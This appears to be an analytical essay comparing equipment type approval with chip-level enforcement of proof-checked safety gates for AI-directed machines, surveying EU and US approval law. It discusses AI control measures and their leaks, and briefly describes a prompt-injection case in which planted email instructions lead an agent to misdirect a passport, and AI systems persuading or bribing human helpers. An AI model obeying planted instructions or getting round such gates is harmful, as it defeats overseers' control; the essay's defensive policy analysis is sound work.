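# Type approval of finished equipment as an alternative to chip-level enforcement of AI safety rules

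## The proposal and the argument for it

Some AI safety researchers propose that dangerous machines should act only after secure hardware has checked a mathematical proof that the action stays within set rules. Governments could require this check in every chip. They could instead require it in finished products, through the kind of approval that aircraft and medical devices already need.

A hypothetical laboratory robot pumps liquids into the small wells of a plastic plate. Each well holds 200 microlitres, and the pump is accurate to within 2 per cent. A researcher, or an AI system working on her behalf, sends the robot a program. An ordinary robot would run it, but this one supplies no power to its pump and arm until a secure part of the machine has accepted a proof that no well will overflow and that the arm will stay inside its cabinet while a vial of live virus is open.

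The *specification* is the rule about wells and vials, written in a formal language that states precisely what the machine may or may not do. Its first half might read v(w, t) ≤ 200 for every well w and every time t, where v is the volume in microlitres. *Proof-carrying code* is a program that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets the specification. The *proof checker* is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, and the *gate* is the secure part of the machine that runs the checker and withholds power or commands until a proof passes. Suppose the program puts three doses of 50 microlitres into one empty well. Even with the pump's error, the total is at most 3 × 50 × 1.02 = 153, so a proof exists and the robot moves. Four doses could come to 204. Because the model of the pump allows this overflow, no proof can exist and the robot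 stays still, although on most days nothing would have spilled.

Finding a proof can be very hard because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is quick. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, cite a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal system that can express mainstream mathematics. The checker runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. This appeals to people worried about AI because an untrusted system can search for the proof, and people need to trust only the checker, the specification and the hardware. How much a proof about a model of a pump guarantees about a real pump is in dispute.

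### What Tegmark and Omohundro proposed

The computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in the 1990s for modest purposes such as type safety, the assurance that a program never treats one kind of data as another. Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, wanted to use proofs to constrain autonomous systems. He thought early systems could provably run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources and shut down reliably under specified conditions. He already saw proof checkers as the foundation of this approach because they are short enough for people to inspect directly.

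Ten years later he and Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, extended the idea to machines of every kind. Their central device is the "provable contract", secure hardware that allows an action only after checking that it complies with a formal specification. "Provably compliant hardware" operates under such a contract. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key and an aircraft that nobody can fly into a building. A "provable meta-contract" governs who may write or change the contracts, for instance by a fixed voting procedure. AI may write the programs and the proofs, but not the checker that verifies the proofs.

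Tegmark and Omohundro sketch a path in three steps. AI first discovers useful algorithms and knowledge. AI then turns these into proof-carrying code. Finally, industry adopts a global standard for hardware and operating systems that run only code with a proof that it meets their specifications, which are as strict as the risk requires. The two authors would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to GPUs (the processors that train and run large AI models), the factories that make them and their supply chains. Elsewhere they name drones, robots and DNA synthesizers.

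It is less clear who would have to build the gate. In one sentence of their text, chip plants sell no GPU without provable safety checks, which puts the duty on the chip, and DNA synthesizers do not operate without a proof of safety, which sounds like a duty on the product. Their comparison for policy is the US Food and Drug Administration's product approval, which requires a company to prove a drug's safety before marketing it. Yet the firms they would bind are "all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware", which could cover a chip designer as easily as a robot maker. The "global industry standard" does not settle the question either, because it assigns certification to nobody.

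Later statements tend to favour chip-level enforcement but leave the question open. In an online discussion, Omohundro argued that provably protecting the hardware AI runs on would allow hard controls on how much computing power AI systems get and on their ability to replicate. In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) expect AI tools to replace flawed software quickly but call replacing insecure hardware "a much larger project". Their list of useful work includes industry standards for verifying software and hardware, but no approval procedure.

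Software developers have less to wait for. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) places an AI agent inside a program called the Airlock, which executes a tool call only with an accepted proof. In its example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip on a budget of 2,000 euros and may send the passport to only one consulate. An email with planted instructions leads the agent to try another address. No valid proof exists for that call, so the Airlock doesn't send the passport, and it doesn't need to detect the planted instructions to stop this. The example involves only bookings, documents and payments, so no motor has to wait for a proof to be checked.

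### Why a rule on chips leaks

Under *chip-level enforcement*, the law would require the gate in the chip, and control would rest on chip designers and factories. Researchers have worked this version out in some detail for AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and could enforce a set of rules on the chip's use. The engineering is unfinished. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats chips that run only compliant work as conceivable but identifies major technical challenges in tamper-proofing. Regulators could at least find the chips, because a fairly small number of multinational companies hold the great majority of them in a limited number of large data centres (Aarne and Petrie, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*,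 2025).

The laboratory robot needs no such chip. A cheap controller can run its pump, and that controller is probably a *mature-node chip*, one made with an older manufacturing process. Such chips made up 88 per cent of world chip sales by volume in 2023, according to Legis1's account of a Congressional Research Service report. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, published in December 2025, lists 1,326 chip factories in production, counting all kinds of chip and including research and pilot lines. For AI chips alone, Aarne and Petrie imagine factories with security cameras, resident inspectors from each major bloc and intensive tests on perhaps one finished device in a thousand. At that rate, sampling, which is one of several layers, would have a 1 − 0.999^1000, or roughly 63 per cent, chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 doctored devices. Repeating all this at hundreds of ordinary factories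 would be a much larger undertaking. Buyers could not easily do the policing themselves. The US Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed 97 companies about their dependence on Chinese chips, rather than about safety gates, and its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* found that 44 per cent could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries. The average car in the survey held more than 1,700 chips, and often nothing visible on a chip shows who made it.

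The number of factories is only part of the problem, and production is concentrated enough that an agreement among five governments would reach most of the supply. Five economies hold nearly 90 per cent of world capacity, the ten largest manufacturers hold about half, and the OECD finds limited scope for one plant to take over another's production. But China and the United States would both have to agree, and someone building a single dangerous machine needs only a handful of controllers, which could come from the remaining tenth of capacity or from old stock. The same part may also drive the pump in a coffee machine or a DNA synthesizer, and nothing in the chip records which. Legislators would therefore have to restrict almost every controller in the world, or exempt the cheap ones and leave robots that use them uncovered.

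### The equipment option

The alternative is *equipment-level enforcement*, in which the law requires the gate in the finished product and the product must be approved before sale or use. The natural way to do this is *type approval*, in which an authority or accredited body examines a sample and its documents, then decides whether all units of that design may be sold or used. A robot's maker would submit a robot and its drawings. Assessors would try to make the arm move without an accepted proof, and the model would go on sale only if they failed. The source of the controller chip would matter much less, at least at first sight. No approval regime is known to require a proof check today.

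Aarne and Petrie come closest to this proposal in print. They suggest building their guarantee processors into particular equipment, such as DNA synthesizers that would block the sequences of extremely dangerous pathogens, and they consider drones that could prove to other states how they are configured. They also see an obvious weakness, at least for military systems, because in a war the owner might replace the guarded chip with an unrestricted one. But their interest is in what states can verify about each other, not in approval before sale. A larger group of researchers has placed Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal in a wider family called Guaranteed Safe AI. *A Framework for Ensuring Robust and Reliable AI Systems* mentions the rigorous certification of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, but as a comparison about safety standards for critical systems in general, not as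 a plan for putting gates into products.

Nobody appears to have combined these pieces into a case for type approval, so the six-premise argument below is a reconstruction. A future advocate might well word it differently.

1. AI does serious physical harm through machines.
2. Those machines fall into product categories that the law can name and stop before sale.
3. Makers can build a gate into them that nobody can bypass in normal use.
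4. Authorities can verify the gate in each type and keep it sound in service.
5. Unapproved and self-built machines are too few or too weak to defeat the purpose.
6. All this costs less, or leaks less, than a rule on chips.

If premises 1 to 5 are all true, an equipment rule works. Premise 6 compares that rule with a rule on chips, so a supporter could accept it while admitting that the equipment rule works only moderately well, as long as the chip rule works worse.

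For the argument to hold for the robot, a statute would have to be able to define "laboratory liquid handler" without also covering aquarium pumps (premise 2). The gate would have to control the only supply of power to the motors, so that a user could not bypass it by sending commands from a laptop (premise 3). An assessor would have to establish this for the robot model being tested, and somebody would have to make sure it stayed true after software updates (premise 4). Students who build similar rigs from hobby motors would have to be rare, or their rigs too crude to matter (premise 5).

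How much failure the argument can tolerate depends on who exploits it. Suppose 95 per cent of the liquid handlers in use have a working gate. The rule then removes most of the risk from a careless program that an AI system sends to whatever robot it happens to control. But an attacker who can choose his robot will look for one of the other 5 per cent, so the average hardly matters. Premise 3 is limited in a similar way, because the words "in normal use" exclude an owner with the tools and time to tamper with the equipment. The argument therefore relies much more on premises 4 and 5.

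### Harm that passes through no gated machine

Premise 1 seems the least doubtful of the six, and both kinds of enforcement depend on it. Tegmark and Omohundro unintentionally provide the best material for testing it. They retell a scenario in which terrorists use an advanced AI to design a virus and write out the steps for making it. The terrorists hire a chemistry laboratory to synthesize the DNA and put it into its protein shell. AI-controlled drones spread the virus over a city, and automated accounts then spread the group's message. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provably safe infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage.

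Gates in equipment could stop the attack at two stages, because the synthesizer and the drone are products that an approval rule might name. But the chemists who put the DNA into its shell are people following instructions, and they could do much of their work with hand tools that no legislature would consider gating. A gate in every controller chip would not help either, because a pipette has no controller. The message campaign is entirely software. The proposed remedy for that stage is proof that an account belongs to a human being, which is unrelated to gates in synthesizers or drones.

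An AI system may easily find human helpers. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expect AI systems to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people. They conclude that small groups of people should not have the power to cause catastrophes, and that secure hardware should allow each action only under exact conditions. This makes sense for a nuclear launch, where the crew has to use equipment that can be locked, but it does not stop someone who has been persuaded to carry a container onto a train.

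Purely digital harm is a separate gap. A gate that withholds power from motors cannot stop theft from a bank or a flood of forged messages, because neither needs a motor. Gates in AI chips might refuse the computation instead, and Tegmark and Omohundro want data-centre GPUs to run only certified programs, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that such a rule could single out malicious use. A search for weaknesses in a computer system is the same computation whether the person running it means to repair them or to break in, and the chip has no reliable access to that context. Aarne and Petrie do see indirect measures, such as operating licences that lapse and chips that run only an approved list of models. These limit who can run which AI, which is a broader policy than checking what a machine is about to do. The Airlock also covers some digital actions, but only when the parties choose to put an agent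 inside it.

Some digital attacks work through physical equipment. Goldhaber and Omohundro think that an AI-powered attack on the power grid, the financial system or communication networks would create a huge demand for secure infrastructure. Of these three, an equipment gate could most clearly protect the grid, because an intruder who wants to cause a blackout has to open circuit breakers, and an industrial controller with a gate could keep them closed.

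The objection that human helpers could do the work is also weaker than it first looks. To stop an attack, a gate only has to block one step that the attacker cannot carry out some other way. In the virus scenario, a synthesizer whose specification excludes the sequence will not produce it, whether the technician at the hired laboratory is deceived, bribed or innocent. Premise 1 can therefore be narrowed to the claim that some serious physical harms need, at some step, a machine whose work people cannot do by hand or with ungated tools. The evidence even for this claim is a scenario and some common sense, and it remains unclear what share of the danger from AI it covers.

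The narrower premise does help in deciding which machines are worth regulating. It is hard to imagine anyone assembling a viral genome base by base without a synthesizer, so controls on synthesizers would matter whoever the attacker is. The value of controlling drones depends on the attacker. A terrorist group can find another way to spread a virus, but an AI system acting without human accomplices would need a drone or something like it.

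## What type approval is and how existing regimes work

Premise 2 of the argument requires a law that can block the sale of an ungated machine. Laws of this general kind already cover radios, machinery and vehicles, though none is known to require a proof check. They differ considerably in who must examine a product before it is sold, and often only the manufacturer does.

### Type approval and its neighbours

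Type approval is a decision about a design, so nobody has to inspect every laboratory robot built to that design. But a robot may differ from the sample that the assessors saw, so most regimes add some control of production.

Under *self-declaration*, the maker states that the product meets the rules and can start selling it without approval from anyone outside the firm. The maker may still have tested the product thoroughly, perhaps at an outside laboratory.

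An authority can also approve machines one at a time. This suits one-off machines, such as a van converted into a camper or a production line built for a single factory. European law on cars and vans covers both individual and type approvals. For farm and forestry vehicles, European law leaves individual approvals to national governments but requires them to accept type approvals under the European rules, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2010)395*.

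A licence to use a machine, such as a driving licence, is issued to a person. A licence for laboratory robots could require training in biosafety, but it would do little about an AI system that sends the robot a program remotely. A gate would still apply in that case, because it works the same way whoever sends the program.

### A robot under US radio rules

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates a very wide range of electronic products because nearly every digital circuit gives off some radio energy, which can interfere with other people's reception. Suppose the maker of the laboratory robot wants to sell it in the United States. The robot's controller gives off radio noise as a by-product, and its Wi-Fi transmits on purpose.

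*Equipment authorization of unintentional radiators*, a rule in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), covers devices that emit radio energy as a by-product. It lets makers of most digital devices choose between certification and a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, unless an exemption applies. It requires certification for only a few products, such as radar detectors and scanning receivers. Wi-Fi transmitters fall under a separate rule and generally need certification.

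Certification is type approval in the strict sense. The maker sends a sample to a test laboratory recognised by the FCC, which measures how strongly and on which frequencies the robot transmits. The maker then submits the test report, circuit diagrams, photographs and manual to a Telecommunication Certification Body, an accredited organisation that decides on the FCC's behalf. Since a reform in 2022, the applicant must also declare that the equipment is not on the FCC's security blacklist, the Covered List, and name an agent in the United States who can receive legal papers, according to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). If the body is satisfied, it issues a grant and the maker puts an FCC identification number on every unit.

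The Supplier's Declaration requires no outside approval. The supplier measures the emissions or shows compliance in some other way, keeps the records, names a responsible party in the United States and ships the robot with a short compliance statement. It sends the FCC a sample or test data only if the FCC asks. In July 2026 the FCC was still inviting comments on whether suppliers should have to register such products.

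One robot can use both routes, certification and declaration. Many makers buy a Wi-Fi module that is already certified, and the rest of the robot may then need only a declaration. The certification body has then examined the radio module but not the arm or the pump. Even if it tested the whole robot, it would measure only radio emissions, so a robot that spills live virus could still pass.

The FCC's division of duties between parts makers and product makers is a more useful model for an equipment rule. According to the eCFR, a firm that sells a subassembly to an equipment manufacturer for further work needs no authorization for it, because the manufacturer must obtain one before selling the resulting product. A gate requirement could divide duties the same way, leaving the supplier of an ordinary controller chip with none.

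### What the CE mark means

Machinery sold in the European Union carries a CE mark. Under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, the mark is the manufacturer's own indication that the machine meets the rules, not an approval. Whether anyone else has examined the machine depends on its category. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive.

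*Conformity assessment* is any procedure, by the maker or an outside body, that establishes whether a product meets its legal requirements. The laboratory robot belongs to none of the categories that the Regulation singles out, so its maker would use "internal production control", a form of self-declaration. The maker assesses the risks, designs the robot to meet the safety requirements, and compiles a technical file with drawings, the risk assessment and test results. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and keeps the file for at least ten years in case an authority asks for it.

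The robot's Wi-Fi falls under a second law, the Radio Equipment Directive of 2014. The maker may again rely on internal control, but for the requirements on radio spectrum it may do so only if it fully applies the *harmonised standards*, European technical standards that the EU has recognised as a way of meeting the law. A maker that departs from them must involve an outside body in checking those requirements. One declaration can cover both laws.

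If the European Commission moved laboratory robots into the strictest category of the Machinery Regulation, the maker would have to involve a *notified body*, a testing or certification organisation that a national government has designated. The maker could choose among three procedures.

In a type examination, the maker applies to one notified body of its choice, hands over the technical file and gives access to a specimen. The body assesses the design, checks that the specimen matches the file and carries out tests. It then either issues a certificate, valid for at most five years, or refuses with detailed reasons. After certification, the maker builds the robots and declares, on its own responsibility, that they match the certified type. The notified body does not have to inspect production under this procedure, so whether later robots match the specimen depends largely on the maker and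 on any checks the authorities make once the robots are on sale.

Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves the maker's system for designing, building and testing robots. Its auditors visit the premises, and at least one of them must have experience of the technology. They review the technical file for one model in each category and keep the firm under surveillance afterwards. A firm with an approved system can bring out another model in the category without a separate type certificate. This matters for a gate because in a type examination somebody outside the firm can try to make the model's arm move without a proof, whereas in a quality audit the assessors mostly judge how well the firm carries out such tests itself.

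The third procedure is unit verification, which approves a single machine. Under all three procedures, the notified body's number appears after the CE mark. If the CE mark has no number, the maker alone decided that the machine complies.

The Regulation also has an intermediate list, which includes circular saws, presses and "logic units to ensure safety functions". Makers of these products may declare conformity themselves if they have fully applied harmonised standards specific to the category. Otherwise they must use one of the outside procedures. A gate sold as a separate component would probably count as such a logic unit. Since no standard for proof-checking gates is known, its maker would need a notified body at first, and could switch to self-declaration once a suitable standard existed.

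This rule would probably not apply to a robot maker that designed its own gate and never sold it separately, because the Regulation's definition of a safety component covers only parts that a firm places on the market independently. Two competing robots could therefore contain identical gates, only one of which an outside body had examined. A legislator could easily fix this by listing embedded gates as well.

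### Vehicles in Europe and the United States

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) covers new vehicles and their systems, components and separate technical units. A braking system or a headlamp can therefore have its own approval before it goes into a delivery van.

The maker applies to the approval authority of one member state, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, with a file describing the van. A technical service, a test organisation that the authority has designated, tests representative vans or supervises the tests. The authority also checks that the factory has arrangements to keep production in line with the approved type. It then grants the approval, which the other member states must accept. The maker supplies a certificate of conformity with each van, so the buyer can register it without another technical inspection.

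Many technical requirements for vehicles come from UN Regulations made under a 1958 agreement. A country that applies one of these regulations must accept approvals granted by other countries under the same regulation, so a Japanese approval of a headlamp can be valid in France. The European Union also recognises a list of UN Regulations as alternatives to its own rules.

This *mutual recognition* would make it easier to get gates into many countries, because a maker would not have to prove to thirty authorities that the same gate is sound. It also makes every country depend on the others' judgement. If one authority approved gates carelessly, makers could apply there and sell everywhere. The European regime has checks on authorities and technical services, but the people doing those checks on gates would need to understand proof checkers.

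The United States has not joined the 1958 agreement, and its government does not approve cars for safety before sale. Under a 1966 act, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards. The maker certifies that each vehicle meets them, attaches a label saying so and starts selling. NHTSA buys and tests some vehicles, and it can order a recall if it finds a violation or a safety defect. American law does require a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before sale for exhaust emissions. The safety system differs from Europe's because of how Congress wrote the statute, and Congress could write another statute differently.

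Self-certification with recalls works fairly well when a fault causes a series of small accidents. A badly designed airbag injures some people, reports accumulate and NHTSA acts. A faulty gate might give no warning until somebody exploits it, and by then the maker could have sold a million vans. The case for approval before sale therefore seems stronger for gates than for most vehicle parts, although a pre-sale test can also miss a faulty gate.

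### Machine learning in European product law

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess one kind of AI, machine learning that performs a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This AI accounts for two of the six categories on the regulation's strictest list, one for components sold separately and one for systems embedded in a machine. For an embedded system, the outside body assesses only that system, not the rest of the machine. The other four categories cover traditional equipment, such as vehicle-servicing lifts and cartridge-operated tools.

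It is uncertain how far this reaches because, as the Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* notes, "self-evolving behaviour" has no official definition. The institute's certification body is a notified body for machinery, so it has had to adopt a working definition, which includes software that learns from data before use as well as software that keeps learning afterwards. Under this definition, a camera that recognises people near a robot and stops the arm needs type examination, even if its neural network never changes after sale. If the term covered only systems that keep learning in use, the same camera would remain on the intermediate list, which includes protective devices that detect people. Its maker could then declare conformity itself, but only if it had fully applied harmonised standards specific to such devices.

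On either reading, the category covers AI that protects people, such as the camera, and leaves out most AI that only gives a robot its tasks. If a language model writes the pipetting program and a conventional controller carries it out, the model performs no safety function, so the requirement does not apply. A gate does perform a safety function, but a proof checker follows fixed rules of logic and learns nothing, so it would not need the compulsory examination either. The law makes a reasonable judgement about which technology is hard to predict, but this category would send neither the untrusted planner nor the gate to an outside body.

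The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds requirements for high-risk AI in products. AI is high-risk if product law requires an outside assessment of the product and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The Act divides product laws into two groups. For the first, which includes radio equipment and medical devices, the Act's requirements apply directly and form part of the product's conformity assessment. For the second, which includes vehicles and aircraft, very little of the Act applies directly, and the EU has to write the Act's requirements into each product law.

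The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from the first group to the second. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must reflect the AI Act's rules and apply by 2 August 2028. This has a practical advantage for advocates of gates, because machinery makers will find the safety rules for their AI in the same law as the rules for guards and emergency stops, and a proof-check duty would most naturally go in that law too.

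The Omnibus otherwise keeps outside assessment narrow. If a product needs outside assessment only because it might disturb radio reception, that does not make its AI high-risk. Under the first group of laws, makers do not have to choose a procedure with an outside body merely because a product contains high-risk AI. The European Union said that late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than it expected. Those standards cover fairly familiar things, such as risk management and record-keeping, so standards for proof checkers would probably take longer.

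### The nearest thing to a proof check

Existing law covers many devices that resemble a gate with a very simple specification. The Machinery Regulation requires lifting machines above a certain capacity to have devices that prevent dangerous movements when the load is too heavy. If the permitted load is 1,000 kilograms, the specification is m ≤ 1,000, and a sensor takes the place of the proof. Alcohol interlocks similarly prevent a car's engine from starting until the driver has passed a breath test. The EU requires new cars to be easy to fit with an interlock, but it does not require the interlock itself.

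For autonomous machines, the Regulation adds that control systems must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". This is close to a specification in ordinary language. For the laboratory robot, the movement space could be the inside of its cabinet and the task could be filling wells without overflowing them. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. Machines must protect safety-critical software against corruption and collect evidence of any intervention in it.

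The evidence required of the maker is much weaker than a proof. The technical file contains calculations, test results and a risk assessment. It also includes the safety software's source code or programming logic, but national authorities can demand this only if they give reasons and need it to check compliance. The European Union also accepts that the state of the art may not allow a maker to meet every safety objective, in which case the machine must come as close as possible. A proof checker, by contrast, keeps the robot from moving if the proof has a gap.

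Radio law comes closest to the Tegmark and Omohundro proposal in its timing, because it calls for a check before a device loads new software. US rules on software-defined radios, whose frequency and power depend on software, require makers to take steps so that the radio loads only software approved with it. Under a similar provision in the Radio Equipment Directive, equipment would accept new software only after somebody had demonstrated that the equipment and software comply in combination. The provision applies only to classes of equipment that the Commission names, and none is known to have been named. In both cases the demonstration takes place outside the device, which at most recognises the approved software. Under the Tegmark and Omohundro proposal, the machine would check the demonstration itself, so it could accept a program that no authority had seen.

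A new duty would therefore combine devices that block dangerous actions with limits on which software may run, which regulators already require separately. Requiring a formal proof would still go well beyond these rules. An assessor can hang 1,100 kilograms on a crane and see whether it lifts the load, but a gate that rejects a few thousand false proofs in testing might still accept another.

### Who has the authority to require it

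The FCC's laws are about communication, so a duty to prevent spilled viruses looks out of place there. But the FCC, which uses equipment authorization to prevent interference, has recently also used it for security. In July 2026 it extended its security bans to devices that contain certain blacklisted firms' *logic-bearing hardware components*, a term that covers nearly any part that uses digital logic.

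In paragraph 19 of the order, the FCC explains why it has independent authority to do this. The Communications Act allows it to regulate radio-frequency devices consistent with the public interest, and four federal appeals court decisions between 2021 and 2024 support the view that this includes national security. The FCC adds that "effective" use of radio includes keeping out devices that pose an unacceptable threat, and that its power over the "external effects" of apparatus covers effects on security.

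If courts accept all of this, the FCC could conceivably apply the same reasoning to robots, since a robot that takes commands over Wi-Fi is a radio-frequency device and a hijacked one might threaten national security. But the four court decisions are weaker support than they may appear, because none of them decided what a device must contain. One concerned the use of federal subsidies to buy equipment from risky suppliers, and the other three concerned Chinese-owned firms' permission to provide telecommunications services. In the same order, the FCC declined to ban parts that were not linked to a specific national security determination, citing a lack of support in the record, and nobody has made such a determination about ungated robots.

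Courts have also limited the FCC's power over equipment. In *Hikvision USA v. FCC* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure" as "unjustifiably broad", even though Congress had expressly ordered the agency to ban the equipment concerned. The court told the FCC to justify a definition that fitted the statute. An older case from the same court is more relevant to the gate. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), the court struck down an FCC order requiring makers of digital television receivers to build in a device that would restrict the copying of marked programmes. It ruled that Congress had given the FCC no authority over what a receiver does once the transmission is over. A gate also acts after the transmission is over, when the command has arrived and the motor is about to turn.

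A new statute would give the FCC much more secure legal authority. Congress passed one for the security bans in 2021, identifying a pending FCC proceeding by its docket number and directing the FCC to adopt the rules. This shows that a legislature can quickly add a new purpose to an old approval regime, at least when the purpose is popular, but it isn't evidence that FCC certification bodies could examine a proof checker.

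The Machinery Regulation has a more suitable purpose, which is to protect health and safety and, where applicable, property and the environment. A gate that keeps a robot's arm away from its operator fits that purpose easily, but one that stops a robot from helping to make a pathogen fits less well. The Regulation's risk assessment concentrates on people in or around the machine, on intended use and on misuse that follows from readily predictable behaviour. It also considers malicious third parties, but they do not include an owner who buys a synthesizer to make a weapon.

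The Commission could act alone on part of this. It may add a category of machinery to the strictest list if the category presents a serious risk and, for example, no harmonised standard covers the relevant requirements or the methods for assessing a new technology are uncertain. It must consider past harm and at least four years of accident data, along with other relevant information, but there would be little accident data on a catastrophe that has never happened. Adding a category would bring in an outside body but would not require a gate. To require one, the EU would have to change the safety requirements themselves. The Commission's new power to amend them covers only high-risk AI and must follow the AI Act, which does not ask for formal proofs, so a general proof-check duty would almost certainly need a vote of the European Parliament and the Council.

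Individual member states have less freedom to add requirements, because they may not obstruct the sale of machinery that complies with the Regulation for reasons the Regulation covers. Denmark, for example, could not on its own require gates in robots on safety grounds. It could set rules for how people use the robots, provided that those rules did not require changes to the machine that were incompatible with the Regulation. The advantage is that an EU rule would apply in all 27 member states at once.

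Vehicle law has the best precedents for requiring an added device. The EU requires carmakers to fit speed-assistance systems to new cars, and approval authorities check for them during type approval. In the United States, Congress ordered NHTSA in 2021 to write a standard for technology that detects a drunk driver and prevents or limits the car's operation, which is effectively a gate. NHTSA missed the November 2024 deadline. US law requires vehicle safety standards to be practicable and stated in objective terms. A standard for gates could meet the second condition by listing false proofs that every gate must reject, but a gate that rejects everything on the list might still accept other false proofs.

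The table compares the regimes as they stand, before anyone adds a proof check to them.

| Regime | Who decides | Before or after sale | Evidence | Examination of software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC certification | Accredited certification body | Before | Emission tests on a sample, diagrams, photographs | Only where it controls the radio |
| FCC Supplier's Declaration | Supplier | Before; the FCC may ask for evidence later | Supplier's own measurements or other evidence | No outside examination |
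| EU machinery, internal control | Maker | Before; authorities may check later | Risk assessment and technical file | By the maker; authorities may request safety source code |
| EU machinery, type examination | Notified body | Before | Technical file, specimen and tests | As part of the safety design |
| EU machinery, full quality assurance | Notified body approves the quality system; maker declares each product | Before, with surveillance afterwards | Audit of the firm and the file for one model per category | Mainly through the maker's own procedures |
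| EU radio equipment | Maker, or a notified body where the maker departs from the standards on radio spectrum | Before; authorities may check later | Technical file and tests | Where it affects compliance |
| EU and UN vehicle approval | National approval authority | Before, with later checks on production | Documents and tests on representative vehicles | Partly, including rules on automated driving |
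| US vehicle safety | Maker | Maker before; NHTSA may test and order recalls after | Maker's own evidence; NHTSA's tests | No approval before sale; NHTSA may investigate defects |

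## What a proof check inside a machine would have to do

Premise 3 is that makers can build dangerous machines with a gate that nobody can bypass in normal use. Engineers have already made most of the pieces of such a gate, but they made them for network software, smart cards and software agents. No machine on sale appears to combine these pieces to control a motor.

### The gate's parts and order of work

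The laboratory robot's gate needs a protected memory that holds the specification and a model of the machine, including the pump's 2 per cent error. It also needs sensor readings, the proof checker, a switch in the supply to the motors and valves, and a short routine that brings the robot to a safe state.

A program or command arrives with its proof. The gate first writes down the statement the proof must establish, using its own copy of the specification, the model and the latest readings. It must do this itself because a sender who chose the statement might attach a valid proof of something irrelevant, such as 2 + 2 = 4. If the checker accepts the proof, the gate supplies power or passes on the command, but only for the exact program or command that the proof covers. Otherwise the robot stays in its safe state, and the sender gets an error message and can try again.

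A safe state is easy to define for this robot, which can stop its pump and brake its arm. Some other machines cannot stop safely. A drone that loses power falls, and a controller in a chemical plant may have to keep cooling water running. Their gates would need a routine that lands the drone or keeps the water flowing without waiting for a proof, and the maker would have to show in advance that this routine is safe. An emergency stop button should also never need a proof.

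The gate would have to sit between the machine's controller and the parts it drives. In an ordinary robot, a controller chip computes the movements and sends signals to a motor drive, the circuit that feeds current to the motor. A gate on the network side of the controller could inspect every incoming program, but a faulty or hijacked controller could still move the arm. A gate between the controller and the motor can block those movements, because the motor gets no current until the gate allows it. A gate can control a valve or a pump in the same way. Ciliberto and colleagues build their Airlock on this principle, which security engineers call complete mediation: every access to a protected object passes through the check that governs it. This position removes the need to trust the controller chip, but not the need to trust the gate's own chip.

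This position also makes the gate's job harder. Next to the motor, the gate receives a stream of pulses, not an instruction to put 50 microlitres into a particular well. If each pulse dispenses 0.1 microlitres, the gate has to count 500 pulses, and track the arm's position throughout, before it can determine anything about that well. The maker could let the gate accept instructions in laboratory terms and generate the pulses itself, but the gate would then contain much of the controller and assessors would have more to examine. Alternatively, the gate could approve a complete schedule of pulses beforehand, then only compare the actual pulses with it. A very small chip can do that, but it works only if the schedule isn't meant to change in response to anything that happens during the run.

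### Programs, jobs and single commands

A gate can check a program when somebody loads it. The proof then has to cover everything the program might do, for any sensor readings. This was the original idea of proof-carrying code, and its great advantage is that the program then runs at full speed. The gate still has to make sure that the program it checked is the one that runs. If the program contains a large neural network, a proof covering all its possible behaviour may not be feasible.

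A gate can also check a job before it starts. A job is one run with known inputs, such as a plate layout and a list of doses. A proof about one plate and one list of doses is much easier to find than a proof about every possible plate. Checking the job suits machines that follow a fixed plan, such as a DNA synthesizer, where the whole sequence is known before the first base is added.

Checking each command as it comes gives an AI system the most freedom, because the system can look at each result and change its plan. Each proof covers one step from the machine's current state. But the AI system has to find a new proof for every step, and the gate has to finish checking in time.

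One robot could use all three. Its maker might prove once that the motion software keeps the arm within its speed limit. The AI system could prove before each job that no well will overflow, and supply a further proof before any departure from the plan.

### How small a checker can be

George Necula and Peter Lee tried proof-carrying code in 1996 on packet filters, very short programs that an operating system runs to sort network traffic. The operating system published its safety rules, which mostly concerned the memory a filter may read or write, and each filter came with a proof that it obeyed them. The system checked each proof once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds on a workstation of the time, and then ran the filter with no further checks.

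Later work applied the same kind of check to smart cards, the chips in bank cards and SIM cards. Some of these cards accept new programs written in bytecode, a compact code for a simplified imaginary computer. A malformed program might read another program's secrets. A *bytecode verifier* prevents this by confirming that every instruction receives data of the right type. The standard method stores the types at each point where the program can branch and goes over the code repeatedly until those types stop changing. That took more working memory than the few kilobytes a typical card had around 2000.

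Eva Rose proposed that a larger computer work out the types and send them with the program as a certificate. The card can then check the certificate in a single pass through the code, which makes this a small-scale form of proof-carrying code. In Xavier Leroy's design, a larger computer first rewrites the program so that each variable keeps one type throughout a procedure and no intermediate results are pending when the program branches. The card still runs a verifier, but the verifier has to store only one set of types at a time.

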